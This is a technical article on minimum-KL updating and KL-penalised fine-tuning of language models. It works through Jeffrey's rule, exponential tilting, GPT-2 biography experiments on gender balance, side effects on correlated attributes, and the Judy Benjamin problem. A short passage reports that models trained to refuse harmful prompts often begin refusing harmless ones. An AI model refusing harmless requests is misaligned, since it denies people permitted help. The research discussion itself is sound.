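# Minimum-KL Updating and Unwanted Shifts in Constrained Fine-Tuning

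## Updating by minimum KL divergence, in belief and in fine-tuning

Minimum-KL updating is a rule for changing a probability distribution to meet a new condition. Among all the distributions that meet the condition, the rule selects the one closest to the old distribution, as measured by Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. Philosophers and statisticians have argued about it since the 1970s as a rule for revising beliefs. The same mathematics governs a common way of fine-tuning language models, in which developers reward some behaviour and penalise the model for moving away from its starting point. Critics have been troubled that the rule can change the probability of something that isn't part of the new condition. If the mathematics carries over to fine-tuning, this property should too, though a trained network differs from an ideal believer in several relevant ways.

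### Language models and the reference model

A language model is a probability distribution over texts. It assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or a piece of a word) given the tokens so far, and multiplying the probabilities of a text's tokens gives the probability of the whole text. Developers usually first train the model to predict the next token across a very large body of text, much of it from the internet. They then fine-tune it, which means training it further for a narrower purpose (Korbak, 2024, *Aligning language models with human preferences*).

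In supervised fine-tuning, developers train the model to give high probability to a fixed set of example outputs. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of texts, a second network (the reward model) learns to predict which text people prefer, and developers train the language model to produce texts that the reward model scores highly. The training objective in this last stage includes a penalty for KL divergence from the reference model, a frozen copy of the language model from before the stage began.

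For an old distribution P and a new one P', the divergence is

D(P'||P) = Σ P'(x) ln [P'(x) / P(x)],

which is the average, under the new distribution, of the log of the ratio between new and old probabilities. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. The divergence is zero when the two distributions agree and positive otherwise. It is not symmetric, so the order of the two arguments matters.

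Suppose an event has prior probability p. The new distribution that makes it certain with the smallest KL divergence from the old one discards every text outside the event and scales up the rest by the same factor. Each remaining text becomes 1/p times as probable as before, so the log ratio is ln(1/p) for all of them, and so is its average, the KL divergence. Khalifa, Elsahar and Dymetman (2020), in *A Distributional Approach to Controlled Text Generation*, measured how often certain words occur in texts from GPT-2, a language model OpenAI released in 2019. "Wikileaks" appeared in about 8 of every 100,000 texts, so making every text mention it requires a divergence of at least ln(12,500), or about 9.4 nats. For "US", which appeared in 7 of every 1,000 texts, the minimum is about 5.0 nats. Requiring "Wikileaks" in only half of all texts lowers its minimum to about 4.0 nats. With the arguments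 swapped, the divergence for the full requirement is infinite, because the old distribution gives positive probability to texts that the new one rules out.

### What the rule prescribes

Given a set C of distributions that meet a constraint, minimum-KL updating replaces a distribution P with the member Q of C that has the smallest D(Q||P). Statisticians call Q the I-projection of P onto C, by analogy with dropping a perpendicular from a point to a plane.

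Take a constraint that divides the possibilities into cells A₁, A₂ and so on, and gives each cell Aᵢ a new probability qᵢ. For every Q that meets it, the divergence splits into two sums:

D(Q||P) = Σ qᵢ ln [qᵢ / P(Aᵢ)] + Σ qᵢ D(Q(·|Aᵢ) || P(·|Aᵢ)).

The constraint fixes the first sum. The second sum measures how much Q changes the proportions within each cell, and it is zero when Q keeps them the same. The minimizing distribution is therefore P'(x) = P(x) × qᵢ / P(Aᵢ) for every x in Aᵢ.

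This is Jeffrey's rule, which the philosopher Richard Jeffrey proposed for experiences that shift someone's probabilities without making anything certain. His stock example is a piece of cloth seen by candlelight. Suppose the viewer gives green, blue and violet probabilities of 0.30, 0.30 and 0.40 before looking, and 0.70, 0.25 and 0.05 afterwards. A green or blue cloth has a 40% chance of being sold the next day, and a violet one has an 80% chance. The rule keeps those conditional chances fixed, so the probability of a sale drops from 0.56 to 0.42. The drop is unsurprising, even though the viewer observed only the colour, because the changed colour probabilities account for all of it.

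Ordinary conditioning is the special case with two cells, E and not-E, in which E gets probability 1. Hamelryck and Mardia (2025), in *AlphaFold's Bayesian Roots in Probability Kinematics*, set out both results and argue that the first version of AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting protein structure, used the rule. AlphaFold had a prior over the angles of a protein's backbone and a separate prediction of the distances between its amino acids. Hamelryck and Mardia interpret its scoring function as multiplying the prior by the ratio of new to old probability for the distances, which is Jeffrey's rule for continuous quantities.

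A constraint may also fix an average. Let f be some numerical feature of a text, and require its average to equal m. The I-projection then has the form

P_λ(x) = P(x) exp(λ f(x)) / Z,

where Z makes the probabilities sum to one and λ is whatever number brings the average to m. Statisticians call this exponential tilting. Imagine a model whose answers contain no web links, one link or two links with probabilities 0.64, 0.32 and 0.04, which makes 0.4 links per answer on average. Its designer wants an average of one. Setting exp(λ) = 4 multiplies the three probabilities by 1, 4 and 16, and after renormalising they are 0.25, 0.50 and 0.25. The average is now one link, at a cost of 0.45 nats.

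To see that nothing cheaper would do, look at the log ratio between the tilted distribution and the old one, which is λ f(x) − ln Z. Its average depends on the average of f and on nothing else, so it comes out the same under every distribution that meets the constraint. Dymetman (2026), in *Exponential families from a single KL identity*, uses this fact to prove, without calculus, that every Q in C satisfies

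D(Q||P) = D(Q||P_λ) + D(P_λ||P).

This is the Pythagorean identity, with divergences in place of squared lengths. The last term does not depend on Q, and the term before it is zero only when Q is P_λ, so P_λ is the unique minimizer. In the example, a model that gave no links half the time and two links the other half would also average one link. Its divergence from the old distribution is 1.14 nats, which is the sum of its divergence from the tilted distribution (0.69) and the tilted distribution's divergence from the old one (0.45). The proof assumes that a suitable λ exists, but for some average-reward targets none does.

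For a feature with only the values 0 and 1, tilting is Jeffrey's rule with two cells. As λ grows without limit, tilting becomes conditioning. Khalifa and colleagues use a theorem that covers both hard requirements and required averages, so a designer can require every text to be about sport and half of the texts to mention a woman.

Tilting preserves the ratio between the probabilities of any two texts with the same value of f, just as Jeffrey's rule preserves proportions inside a cell. It can still change the averages of other features. As λ rises, the average of another feature g changes at a rate equal to the covariance of f and g under the current tilted distribution. If answers with links also tend to be long, then requiring more links makes answers longer on average, even though the constraint applies only to links. The reference model and the constraint determine the direction and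 size of this shift, but whether it is unwanted depends on the designer.

### Arguments for the rule

In 1957, E. T. Jaynes argued for the principle of maximum entropy, which is minimum-KL updating from a uniform prior. He reasoned that if one knows only the averages of some quantities in a system, the distribution with the greatest entropy is the least biased choice, because any other would add information one does not have. He applied this argument to statistical mechanics, where it recovers the standard formulas. The argument assumes that a uniform prior fairly represents ignorance, so it does not by itself justify minimum-KL updating from an arbitrary prior, especially one as far from uniform as a language model.

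In 1980, John Shore and Rodney Johnson tried to do without that assumption. They asked which updating methods give the same answer when the same problem can be set up in two ways. For instance, a change of coordinates should make no difference, and two independent systems should give the same result whether treated separately or together. They concluded that, among methods that minimise some function, only those equivalent to minimum-KL updating meet these requirements. Jizba and Korbel (2019), in *Maximum Entropy Principle in statistical inference*, dispute this uniqueness. They argue that Shore and Johnson's axioms admit a considerably wider class of entropies, which would make minimum-KL updating one of several consistent methods.

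P. M. Williams, also in 1980, argued for the principle of least change on the grounds that it yields both conditioning and Jeffrey's rule. Someone who already accepts those rules therefore has some reason to accept the principle in cases those rules don't cover. Bas van Fraassen's *A Problem for Relative Information Minimizers in Probability Kinematics* (1981) called Williams's case "persuasive and insightful" and then objected to it with what became known as the Judy Benjamin problem.

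All of these arguments start from a given constraint. They address how to get from that constraint to the new distribution, but not how to choose a constraint that captures a message or an experience, which is the subject of much of the later debate.

### A KL penalty selects an I-projection

In KL-regularised reinforcement learning the developer picks a reward function r and a positive number β, and trains the model to maximise

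J(Q) = (average of r under Q) − β D(Q||P),

where P is the reference model and Q the model in training. The number β is the price of a nat in units of reward. To find the best possible Q, define a target distribution

T(x) = P(x) exp(r(x)/β) / Z.

Taking logarithms and rearranging gives r(x) = β ln [T(x)/P(x)] + β ln Z. Put this in place of r in the objective, and the terms in P cancel:

J(Q) = β ln Z − β D(Q||T).

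The first term is constant, so the objective is greatest when the divergence from T is zero, which happens only when Q equals T.

The target T is an exponential tilt of the reference model P, with the reward as the feature and λ = 1/β. It is also an I-projection, because it is the closest distribution to P among all those with the same average reward as T. Any other distribution with that average reward has the same first term in J but a lower J overall, so it must be further from P. If the designer in the earlier example gives one point of reward per link and sets β to about 0.72, the optimum is again 0.25, 0.50 and 0.25.

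In practice, developers set β rather than the average reward. *Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment* (Yang, Salamatian and colleagues, 2024) instead fixes a limit on KL divergence, finds the highest reward possible within it, and arrives at the same family of tilted distributions. Setting β, limiting the KL divergence and requiring a given average reward are three ways to pick a point on the same curve. These results are proved for distributions in general and don't address what a neural network can learn. Dymetman traces the formula back through control theory and earlier reinforcement learning, and remarks that the fine-tuning literature largely rediscovered it.

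### The Bayesian reading

Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, made the connection to belief revision explicit. Without the penalty, the optimum puts all its probability on the highest-scoring text, or on several if they tie, even when the reward captures human preferences perfectly. A model that could write only one text would be useless, however good that text was. Adding the penalty changes the optimum to T, which they interpret as a Bayesian posterior, with the reference model as the prior and the factor exp(r(x)/β) representing the evidence.

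Their derivation introduces a yes-or-no variable O, for "optimal", and sets the probability of O given a text x to exp(r(x)). Rewards must be zero or below for this to be a valid probability. By Bayes' theorem, the distribution of texts given O is then P(x) exp(r(x)) / Z, which is T with β = 1. If r(x) is the log of the probability that x is inoffensive, T is the reference model conditioned on the text being inoffensive. Fine-tuning becomes variational inference, a standard technique that searches a limited family of distributions for the one closest to a posterior that cannot be used directly.

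A requirement that allows no exceptions is simpler still. To stop a dialogue system from cursing, one multiplies the reference model's probability for each text x by a filter b(x), which is 1 if the text has no curse words and 0 if it has any, then renormalises. (The paper and Korbak's thesis both swap these two values by mistake, but the surrounding reasoning requires the version given here.) Generating texts from the reference model and discarding those with curses yields the same distribution without training. Korbak and colleagues use this to distinguish between specifying the wrong target and failing to reach the right one in training.

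The algebra is exact, but calling the reward "evidence" is loose, because the designer stipulates the reward instead of observing that a text is optimal. Halving β squares the factor exp(r(x)/β), just as a second, independent piece of equally strong evidence would, yet developers can halve β whenever the results look better, without observing anything new about the text.

Korbak and colleagues call their proposal preliminary, noting that it gives little guidance on practical settings and does not account for some regularities in the experiments. One such regularity, found by Yuntao Bai and colleagues at Anthropic, is that average reward during training is roughly linear in the square root of D(model||reference). A short calculation gives a possible explanation. For a small tilt λ, and a reward with variance σ² under the reference model, average reward rises by about λσ² while the divergence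 grows to about λ²σ²/2. The rise in reward is then about σ times the square root of twice the divergence. This would explain the pattern if the model stayed close to the tilted family throughout training, which the calculation assumes without proof.

### Three divergences that are easy to confuse

The penalty uses the divergence D(model||reference). As derived above, maximising the whole objective is equivalent to minimising D(model||target). Supervised training on examples drawn from the target instead minimises D(target||model), which has the arguments reversed.

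In the earlier example of answers with links, suppose training has produced a model that gives no link, one link and two links with probabilities 0.20, 0.79 and 0.01. The target probabilities were 0.25, 0.50 and 0.25.

| Quantity | First argument | Second argument | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| KL penalty, before multiplying by β | trained model | reference model | 0.47 nats |
| Distance to the ideal target | trained model | target | 0.28 nats |
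| Supervised loss, up to a constant | target | trained model | 0.63 nats |

The supervised loss is more than twice the distance to the target because a quarter of the target's answers contain two links, and the model has almost stopped giving such answers. The loss is an average under the target, so it gives them full weight, while the distance is an average under the model and hardly counts them. The penalty doesn't indicate how large either one is, since it would be zero for a model that had learned nothing.

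The M-projection of a target distribution onto a family is the member q that minimises D(target||q). Dymetman shows that, for an exponential family, this is the member whose averages match those of the target, provided such a member exists. Khalifa and colleagues use both projections. They define their target by an I-projection, then train the model towards it by minimising D(target||model).

The labels "forward" and "reverse" are used inconsistently, so it is clearer to write out the divergence's two arguments in order. Khalifa and colleagues call the divergence "forward" in the diagram that presents their target and "reverse" in their list of metrics, although in both places the new distribution is the first argument and GPT-2 is the second. Dymetman's "reverse I-projection" is the M-projection, which minimises what machine-learning papers commonly call the forward KL.

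### Where fine-tuning and belief revision differ

Believers adopt a constraint because they have learned something, or think they have, whereas developers adopt one because they want a certain result. The philosophical objections to the rule therefore have less force in fine-tuning. A believer is arguably irrational if the rule changes a belief to which the evidence was irrelevant. The same shift makes a model neither rational nor irrational, and the developer only has to decide whether it is welcome. The defences of the rule are also weaker in fine-tuning. Consistency between two ways of setting up a problem gives believers a reason to prefer KL divergence, but developers use the penalty mostly because it keeps the model fluent and varied. The prediction of a shift still holds, because it follows from arithmetic regardless of why the constraint was chosen.

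Fine-tuning cannot change which prompts users write, so Yang and colleagues define a language model as a distribution over responses given a prompt, and apply the KL limit to each prompt separately. In an unrestricted I-projection over pairs of prompt and response, tilting the pairs by exp(r/β) would multiply each prompt's probability by that prompt's own normalising constant, so prompts with well-rewarded answers would become more common. Some puzzles from epistemology depend on a change in the probability of the condition under which something holds. That probability cannot change when the condition is in the prompt, but it can when the model writes the condition itself, for example by choosing a topic early in its answer.

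Developers also measure the divergence on the prompts they train with and commonly report the average, which can hide large changes on a few prompts. For example, a model might include "Wikileaks" in every reply to one prompt in a hundred and leave all other replies unchanged. If the word's earlier frequency was the one Khalifa and colleagues measured, the average divergence would be only 0.094 nats. The penalty does not apply to prompts outside the training set, so the model's behaviour there depends on how the network generalises, which the theory of I-projections does not predict.

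A network only approximates the projection. Korbak and colleagues note that a given network may be unable to represent the target distribution. Training may also stop early. Khalifa and colleagues stopped after 30,000 steps, when the average share of texts meeting the requirement across 17 experiments was still rising and below 100%. Their experiments on biographies also fell short of their targets.

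Yang and colleagues partly remedy this with a bound. If a model stays within the KL budget and its average reward is within ε of the best possible, its divergence from the ideal tilted distribution is at most λε. In the example with links, λ is about 1.39, so a shortfall of 0.05 links per answer allows a divergence of up to 0.07 nats. By Pinsker's inequality, which uses KL divergence to bound differences in probability, 0.07 nats still allows an event's probability to be off by as much as 0.19. A trained model can therefore come close to the best reward for its budget and still show a sizeable shift that the projection does not predict, or lack one that it predicts.

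## Requiring half of all biographies to be about women

Khalifa, Elsahar and Dymetman's method, Generation with Distributional Control, applies minimum-KL updating directly. A designer chooses what share of texts should have some feature, a program computes the I-projection of the language model onto that requirement, and training then moves a network towards the result. To test required shares, Khalifa and colleagues fine-tuned the smallest version of GPT-2 on 700,000 Wikipedia biographies. Only 7.4% of the biographies this model wrote were about women, compared with about 18.6% of those in English Wikipedia. The researchers wanted to raise the model's share to 50%.

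They classified each text by the proportion of its pronouns that were "she", "her", "hers" or "herself". The texts were only 40 tokens long, so some probably had no pronouns and fell outside the women's group by default. Below, "men's biographies" means all the texts outside that group.

### From a required share to a trained model

With a single yes-or-no feature, Jeffrey's rule gives the target distribution. The odds that a biography is about a woman must rise from 0.074/0.926 to 1, so exp(λ) is 12.5 and λ is 2.53. Each woman's biography becomes 6.8 times as probable as before, and each man's becomes 0.54 times as probable. The KL divergence from the original distribution is 0.65 nats.

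Several overlapping requirements have no such shortcut, so Khalifa and colleagues estimate the λs from samples. They generate 20,000 texts from the original model, then weight each text by the exponential of the sum of its features, each multiplied by its λ. The weighted average of a feature estimates its average under the tilted distribution, a method called importance sampling. A program adjusts the λs until the squared differences between the estimates and the required values add up to less than 0.01.

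The result is a formula for how probable any text is relative to any other, but it provides no direct way to generate texts, so a second step trains a network to do that. The program draws texts from a proposal distribution, which at first is the original model, and trains the network to make each one more probable. The strength of each update is proportional to the ratio between the text's probability under the target and under the proposal. In the biography experiment, this ratio starts out 12.5 times as large for biographies of women as for biographies of men, so training begins as ordinary supervised fine-tuning on the model's own writing, with the biographies of women weighted more heavily.

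Whenever the trained network gets closer to the target than the current proposal is, it replaces that proposal. Texts with rare features then appear more often in the samples, so the network learns those features faster.

Training with a KL penalty and one point of reward for each biography of a woman would have the same optimum if the designer set β to 1/λ, or about 0.40. A model trained perfectly with that reward and penalty would therefore have any side effects that the ideal target has.

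### Results

The researchers ran six experiments. One required only that half the biographies be about women, another specified shares for four groups of professions, and the other four required that half the biographies be about women and that every biography feature the same profession. The researchers identified professions using lists of words such as "footballer" and "swimmer".

| Experiment | Feature | Before | Required | After |
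|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women only | Women | 7.4% | 50% | 36.7% |
| Professions only | Art | 10.9% | 40% | 31.6% |
| | Science | 1.5% | 40% | 20.1% |
| | Business and politics | 10.9% | 10% | 10.2% |
| | Sport | 19.5% | 10% | 11.9% |
| Women and sport | Women | 7.4% | 50% | 31.9% |
| | Sport | 17.5% | 100% | 92.9% |
| Women and art | Women | 7.4% | 50% | 36.6% |
| | Art | 11.4% | 100% | 88.6% |
| Women and business | Women | 7.4% | 50% | 37.7% |
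| | Business and politics | 10.1% | 100% | 82.4% |
| Women and science | Women | 7.4% | 50% | 28.8% |
| | Science | 1.2% | 100% | 74.7% |

The paper's main text gives 35.6% instead of 36.7% for the experiment on women alone. The difference is about one standard error for a sample of 2,048 texts, the number the researchers generated at each evaluation.

Every share moved in the required direction and none overshot its target. Khalifa and colleagues describe the profession results as close to the desired values, which is fair for business and sport, but science reached only half its target. In the four mixed experiments, the rarer the required profession was at the start, the lower its final share. Making every text about sport requires a KL divergence of at least 1.7 nats. The minimum for science is 4.4 nats, and science ended up furthest from 100%.

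### Why the model fell short

To find out whether GPT-2 could learn such a target, Khalifa and colleagues ran a separate test with the word "amazing". They generated a million texts from GPT-2, which took about 48 hours, and kept the 4,600 that contained the word. These are exact samples from the I-projection for the requirement that every text contain "amazing", so neither an inaccurate λ nor a poor proposal could affect the result. They held back 500 texts for validation and fine-tuned GPT-2 on the rest. The validation loss was lowest when only about 56% of the model's output contained the word. Further training raised both the percentage and the validation loss, a sign that the model was memorising its training texts.

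A formula in *Attribute Controlled Fine-tuning for Large Language Models* (Meng, Mehrabi and colleagues, 2024) helps explain the difficulty. To generate texts from the ideal target for a requirement that every text must meet, a model must multiply the original probability of each possible next token by the chance that the text will meet the requirement if the original model continues from there. The network has to learn that chance for every partial text. Khalifa and colleagues mention an extreme case, a requirement based on a hash function that about half of all texts satisfy. The I-projection is then only 0.69 nats from the original model in KL divergence, but it is practically unlearnable because partial texts contain no usable clue about which endings will pass.

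The "amazing" test doesn't fully explain the result for women. It used about 4,100 training texts, and a larger set might have delayed the overfitting. Gender should also be easier to learn to predict than whether one word will eventually appear, since a first name near the start of a biography often reveals the person's gender.

The tolerance in the sampling step may account for much of the gap. A squared error of 0.01 allows a single share to be off by ten percentage points. If the search began at λ = 0 and stopped as soon as it came within the tolerance, the fitted target would have been about 40% women, and the network would have fallen only three or four points short of it. For science, the tolerance can explain at most half of the 20-point gap. Generating the evaluation texts with nucleus sampling may also contribute. This method drops the least likely tokens at each step, so the measured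 shares can differ from those under the model's full distribution.

### The predicted fall in sport

The requirement on women applies only to gender, but the I-projection can also change the mix of professions. The target consists of half the original model's women's biographies and half its men's, with proportions inside each group unchanged. The share of texts about sport therefore changes by

(change in the share of women) × (sport's share among women − sport's share among men).

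Suppose 5% of the women's biographies concern sport. For the overall share to be 19.5%, the share among men's biographies must be about 20.7%. If half the biographies are about women, the overall share becomes the average of the two, about 12.8%. The requirement would thus remove a third of the sport biographies, although it places no condition on sport. The model actually reached 36.7% women, which gives a predicted sport share of 14.9%.

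The 5% is invented, and the published totals do little to narrow it down. The predicted share of sport biographies after the update could range from 10.5%, if none of the original women's biographies are about sport, to 56.5%, if all of them are. Counting women's and men's sport biographies in the original model's output would give a single prediction before any training. The paper's tables don't give professions for the experiment that constrained only gender, so they can't be used to test the prediction in that case. A proper test would calculate the prediction using the share of women the trained model actually produces, then compare it with that model's share of sport biographies. A large difference would indicate an effect of training that the I-projection doesn't explain.

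The same reasoning applies to anything else that differs between the two groups, such as nationality or date of birth. It also applies to stereotypes within the women's biographies, so the ideal target leaves them unchanged. If 5% of women's biographies were about sport before, 5% still are afterwards, although there are more women's biographies of every kind.

### Reweighting and intervening

Minimum-KL updating changes how often a model writes the texts it could already write. A designer may instead want the same collection of biographies with some of the subjects' genders changed and their professions left alone. That would be an intervention, which changes one thing while holding specified others fixed. In the example, it would keep sport at 19.5% overall and raise it to 19.5% among women.

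The result of an intervention depends on what the designer holds fixed. Biographies usually give a name before a profession, so if the designer started half the texts with women's names and let the original model continue, the professions would follow the model's existing associations with those names. The share in sport would again fall to around 12.8%. The designer can avoid this only by holding profession fixed.

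The computer scientist Judea Pearl raised a related objection to MaxEnt in the 1980s. Information about how an effect depends on its cause should not, by itself, alter the probability of the cause, but under MaxEnt it can. For example, suppose a switch may be on or off and a lamp lit or unlit, with all four combinations equally probable. Learning that the lamp is never lit when the switch is off rules out one combination and leaves the other three with probability 1/3 each, so the probability that the switch is on rises from 1/2 to 2/3. It seems odd that learning about the wiring should change one's belief about the position of the switch. Janzing (2021), in *Causal versions of Maximum Entropy and Principle of Insufficient Reason*, notes that in general the update shifts probability toward values of the cause that leave more possibilities open for the effect. He defends a causal version of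 the principle that treats constraints on the cause separately from constraints on the mechanism that produces the effect.

Daniel Hunter had earlier defended the original principle. In *Causality and maximum entropy updating* (1989), he argued that the trouble comes from expressing causal information as a conditional probability, when it is about what would happen under different circumstances. The lamp example supports his argument. There are eight equally probable possibilities, each defined by the position of the switch, what the lamp would do if the switch were off, and what it would do if the switch were on. Learning that the lamp would be unlit if the switch were off removes four of them, two for each position of the switch, so the probability that the switch is on stays at 1/2.

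Hunter's approach works here because the initial distribution makes the switch independent of the wiring. It is harder to apply to a language model, which assigns probabilities to texts but not to how a given text would have read if its subject had been a woman. The designer would have to supply this information, for instance by writing matched versions of the same biography.

### Constraining professions as well

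A simpler remedy is to add requirements about professions. The table shows the results for a hypothetical case in which sport initially accounts for 5% of women's biographies. Each row after the first gives the I-projection for a different set of requirements.

| Requirement | Sport, all texts | Sport, women | Sport, men | Cost in nats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 19.5% | 5.0% | 20.7% | 0 |
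| Half of all texts about women | 12.8% | 5.0% | 20.7% | 0.65 |
| The same, with sport kept at 19.5% | 19.5% | 8.2% | 30.8% | 0.67 |
| Half women within sport and half within the rest | 10.5% | 10.5% | 10.5% | 0.68 |
| The same, with sport kept at 19.5% | 19.5% | 19.5% | 19.5% | 0.71 |

Fixing the total share of sport restores the total, but mostly by adding sport to the men's biographies. Requiring an even split between women and men within sport and within everything else makes the share of sport the same for both, but cuts it almost in half. A requirement about gender given profession has therefore changed the share of the profession, much as the wiring affected the switch. This happens because balancing the sport biographies, where women are rarest, requires a KL divergence of 1.30 nats per text, compared with 0.57 for the rest, so moving probability away from sport lowers the overall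 divergence. Only the last set of requirements matches the designer's intended intervention for gender and sport.

The divergence is only 0.07 nats more than for the requirement on women alone, but the practical difficulties are greater. In the example, biographies of women in sport make up 0.37% of the original output, or about 74 of the 20,000 texts used to estimate λ, and they must become 26 times as common. Women scientists would be rarer still, with about 22 in the sample if women were as common in science as in the other biographies. Estimates from so few texts are noisy, and the results for science suggest that training would be difficult too. The designer also has to choose a share for every profession, and features without a constraint can still shift. Khalifa and colleagues show that designers can add constraints one after another, so they need not foresee every problem at the start.

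### Later experiments on controlled distributions

Another way to hold profession fixed is to put it in the prompt. *Controlling Distributional Bias in Multi-Round LLM Generation via KL-Optimized Fine-Tuning* (Jiang, Keleg and colleagues, 2026) does this for 39 occupations in the UK and the US. In some experiments the target was for men and women to appear equally often in each occupation, and in others it was to match employment statistics. Before answering, the model writes a "steering token" that stands for a gender. One part of the training loss matches the probabilities of these tokens to the target, and another trains the model to write an answer that fits the token.

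This worked well for short answers. When the target was an even gender split for British occupations, the average gap between the actual and required share fell from 31 percentage points to 5 for Qwen2.5-7B, one of the models Jiang and colleagues tested. Ordinary supervised fine-tuning reduced it to 8. But when they asked for a story about a day in the life of someone in the occupation, the gap was 34 points both before and after training. They suggest that a model's associations between gender and occupation become harder to override as texts get longer.

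The method only partly matches the formula for an I-projection. Its KL term is D(target||model), calculated over the steering tokens, and does not measure distance from the original model. If the answers for each gender kept their original proportions, the result would be Jeffrey's rule applied separately to each prompt, but the other part of the loss also changes the answers. Scores on general tests of knowledge and mathematics barely changed, though these tests would not detect whether stories about women had changed in tone or setting.

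Czolgowski and Iyasele (2026), in *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models*, looked for side effects more directly. They described 63 personas to a model, each defined by country, sex, age and education, and asked it to rate how important God was in each persona's life on a scale from 1 to 10. They compared the answers with those of real people in the World Values Survey using Wasserstein distance, which reflects how far probability would have to move along the scale to make the two distributions match.

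The researchers fine-tuned Bielik-11B, a Polish model, on the five personas it matched worst, all of them American. The 1,180 training examples came from survey questions unrelated to religion, but the researchers wanted the training to change these personas' answers about God too. The five personas' distance from the survey fell by 16.8% on average.

Across the other 58 personas, the average change was small and not statistically significant, but it combined large changes in opposite directions. The distance grew by 50.2% on average for Chinese personas, with 20 of 23 getting worse, and shrank by 10.4% for Slovak ones, with 20 of 23 getting better. Fine-tuning had pushed answers towards greater religiosity in general, which brought them closer to those of Slovak respondents but further from those of Chinese respondents, 52% of whom had chosen the lowest value. In a similar experiment on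 the smaller Qwen3-4B, even four of the five Chinese personas used for training got worse, while most American personas improved.

These results resemble a predicted shift in a correlated attribute, but the formula does not explain them. Czolgowski and Iyasele used plain supervised fine-tuning with no KL constraint. The prompt also named the country, so minimum-KL updating applied to each prompt separately would have left the answers for Chinese personas unchanged. A better explanation is that the network uses the same weights for every persona, so an adjustment learned from American examples spread to the others. The evidence comes from a single survey question, but it shows how an average can hide damage to one group.

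In *Every Sample Counts*, Hounie, Boero and Ribeiro (2026) propose to prevent such damage by constraining individual training examples instead of their average. A constraint on the average has a single multiplier, like the λ in exponential tilting, whereas their method learns a separate multiplier for each example. Their safety experiment minimises KL divergence from a helpful model while setting a minimum probability of refusal for every harmful prompt. It also sets a maximum for every harmless prompt, because models trained to refuse harmful requests often start refusing harmless ones. As with fixing the share of sport, designers can add such a constraint only if they already expect the side effect.

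## The Judy Benjamin problem

In the biography example, requiring an even split between women and men, both within sport and within everything else, also reduced the share of biographies about sport. Bas van Fraassen found the same effect in 1981, in a much smaller example about a lost soldier. Philosophers still disagree about whether this effect is a flaw in minimum-KL updating.

His paper, *A Problem for Relative Information Minimizers in Probability Kinematics*, takes its main character from the film *Private Benjamin*. Judy Benjamin and her Blue Army patrol are lost during war games. Half of the area is Blue territory and half is Red, and each half contains a Headquarters Company area and a Second Company area. Judy gives each of the four quarters a probability of 1/4. She reaches her headquarters by radio, and the duty officer says he doesn't know whether she is in Red territory, but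 that if she is, the probability is 3/4 that she is in the Red Headquarters area. The radio then fails. The problem is to determine what probability she should now give to being in Blue territory.

The intuitive answer is still 1/2, since the officer told her only what to expect if she is in Red territory. In *Learning ‘If’*, McNamara (2024) sets out the conditions a solution seems to need. Judy's probability of being in the Headquarters area, given that she is in Red territory, should become 3/4. Her probability of being in Red territory should stay at 1/2. Her conditional probabilities within Red Headquarters, within Red Second Company and within Blue should also stay the same. Minimum-KL updating meets all of these conditions except keeping the probability of Red territory at 1/2.

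### Solving for Judy's new probabilities

The message doesn't distinguish between the two Blue areas, so three cells are enough: Red Headquarters (1/4), Red Second Company (1/4) and Blue (1/2). Exponential tilting requires a constraint on an average, so van Fraassen expresses the required conditional probability as the average of a feature that equals 1 in Red Headquarters, 0 in Red Second Company and 3/4 in Blue. Because the feature equals 3/4 in Blue, its overall average is 3/4 exactly when the Headquarters area has probability 3/4 given Red, however probable Blue is.

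Tilting multiplies the three prior probabilities by exp(λ), 1 and exp(3λ/4). The two Red areas started out equally probable and must end up in a ratio of three to one, so exp(λ) is 3. The factor for Blue is then the fourth root of 27, about 2.28. The three products are 0.75, 0.25 and 1.14. Dividing by their total gives 0.351 for Red Headquarters, 0.117 for Red Second Company and 0.533 for Blue. (Van Fraassen's rounded arithmetic gives 0.532 for Blue.)

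Judy has become slightly more confident that she is in friendly territory. The effect grows as the officer's figure becomes more extreme.

| Headquarters area, given Red | Red Headquarters | Red Second Company | Blue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 (no change) | 0.250 | 0.250 | 0.500 |
| 3/4 | 0.351 | 0.117 | 0.533 |
| 7/8 | 0.369 | 0.053 | 0.578 |
| 0.99 | 0.342 | 0.003 | 0.654 |
| Approaching 1 | 0.333 | 0 | 0.667 |

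The rise in Blue's probability has nothing to do with the danger of being in the enemy's headquarters area, though van Fraassen joked that this danger was making Judy indulge in wishful thinking. If the officer had said that the probability of the Headquarters area was 1/4 if she was in Red territory, making the Second Company area the more likely one, the probability of Blue would still have risen to 0.533.

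### The law behind the shift

Take any condition A, with old probability a and new probability b, and suppose the constraint fixes the new distribution of outcomes given A. The divergence of the new distribution Q from the old distribution P splits up much as it did for Jeffrey's rule:

D(Q||P) = b ln(b/a) + (1 − b) ln[(1 − b)/(1 − a)] + bD + (1 − b)D₀.

Here D is the divergence of the new conditional distribution given A from the old one, and D₀ is the same quantity given not-A. The constraint fixes D. It puts no condition on what happens when A is false, so the minimum has D₀ = 0, and only b is left to choose. Setting the derivative with respect to b to zero gives

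b/(1 − b) = [a/(1 − a)] × exp(−D).

The expression is convex in b, so this is the minimum. If the constraint fixes only part of the conditional distribution, such as an average, the same formula holds, with D as the smallest divergence among the conditional distributions that meet the constraint.

D is never negative, so the odds of A never rise, and they fall whenever the conditional distribution changes. For Judy, D is 0.131 nats, so the odds of Red fall from 1 to 0.877 and its probability falls from 0.5 to 0.467.

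The shift comes from the term bD. KL divergence is an average under the new distribution, so a change in the probabilities conditional on A is weighted by A's new probability. Making A less likely therefore lowers the total divergence, until a further decrease in A's probability would add more divergence than it removes. The reduction can be very small. In Judy's case, the divergence is 0.0654 nats if Red stays at 1/2 and 0.0633 nats at the minimum.

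When a constraint also changes what happens if A is false, D₀ is no longer zero and the odds of A are multiplied by exp(D₀ − D). This explains the fall in sport biographies. D is 1.30 nats and D₀ is 0.57, so the odds of sport are multiplied by exp(−0.73), or 0.48.

### In defence of the shift

P. M. Williams, whose case for the principle van Fraassen was criticising, sent him a reply that appears as a footnote in the published paper. In it he considers the limit in the last row of the table, where the Headquarters area has probability 1 given Red, so Judy is certain that she isn't in the Red Second Company area. Ordinary conditioning removes that quarter and rescales the remaining three, which leaves 1/3 for Red Headquarters and 2/3 for Blue. Minimum-KL updating gives the same answer.

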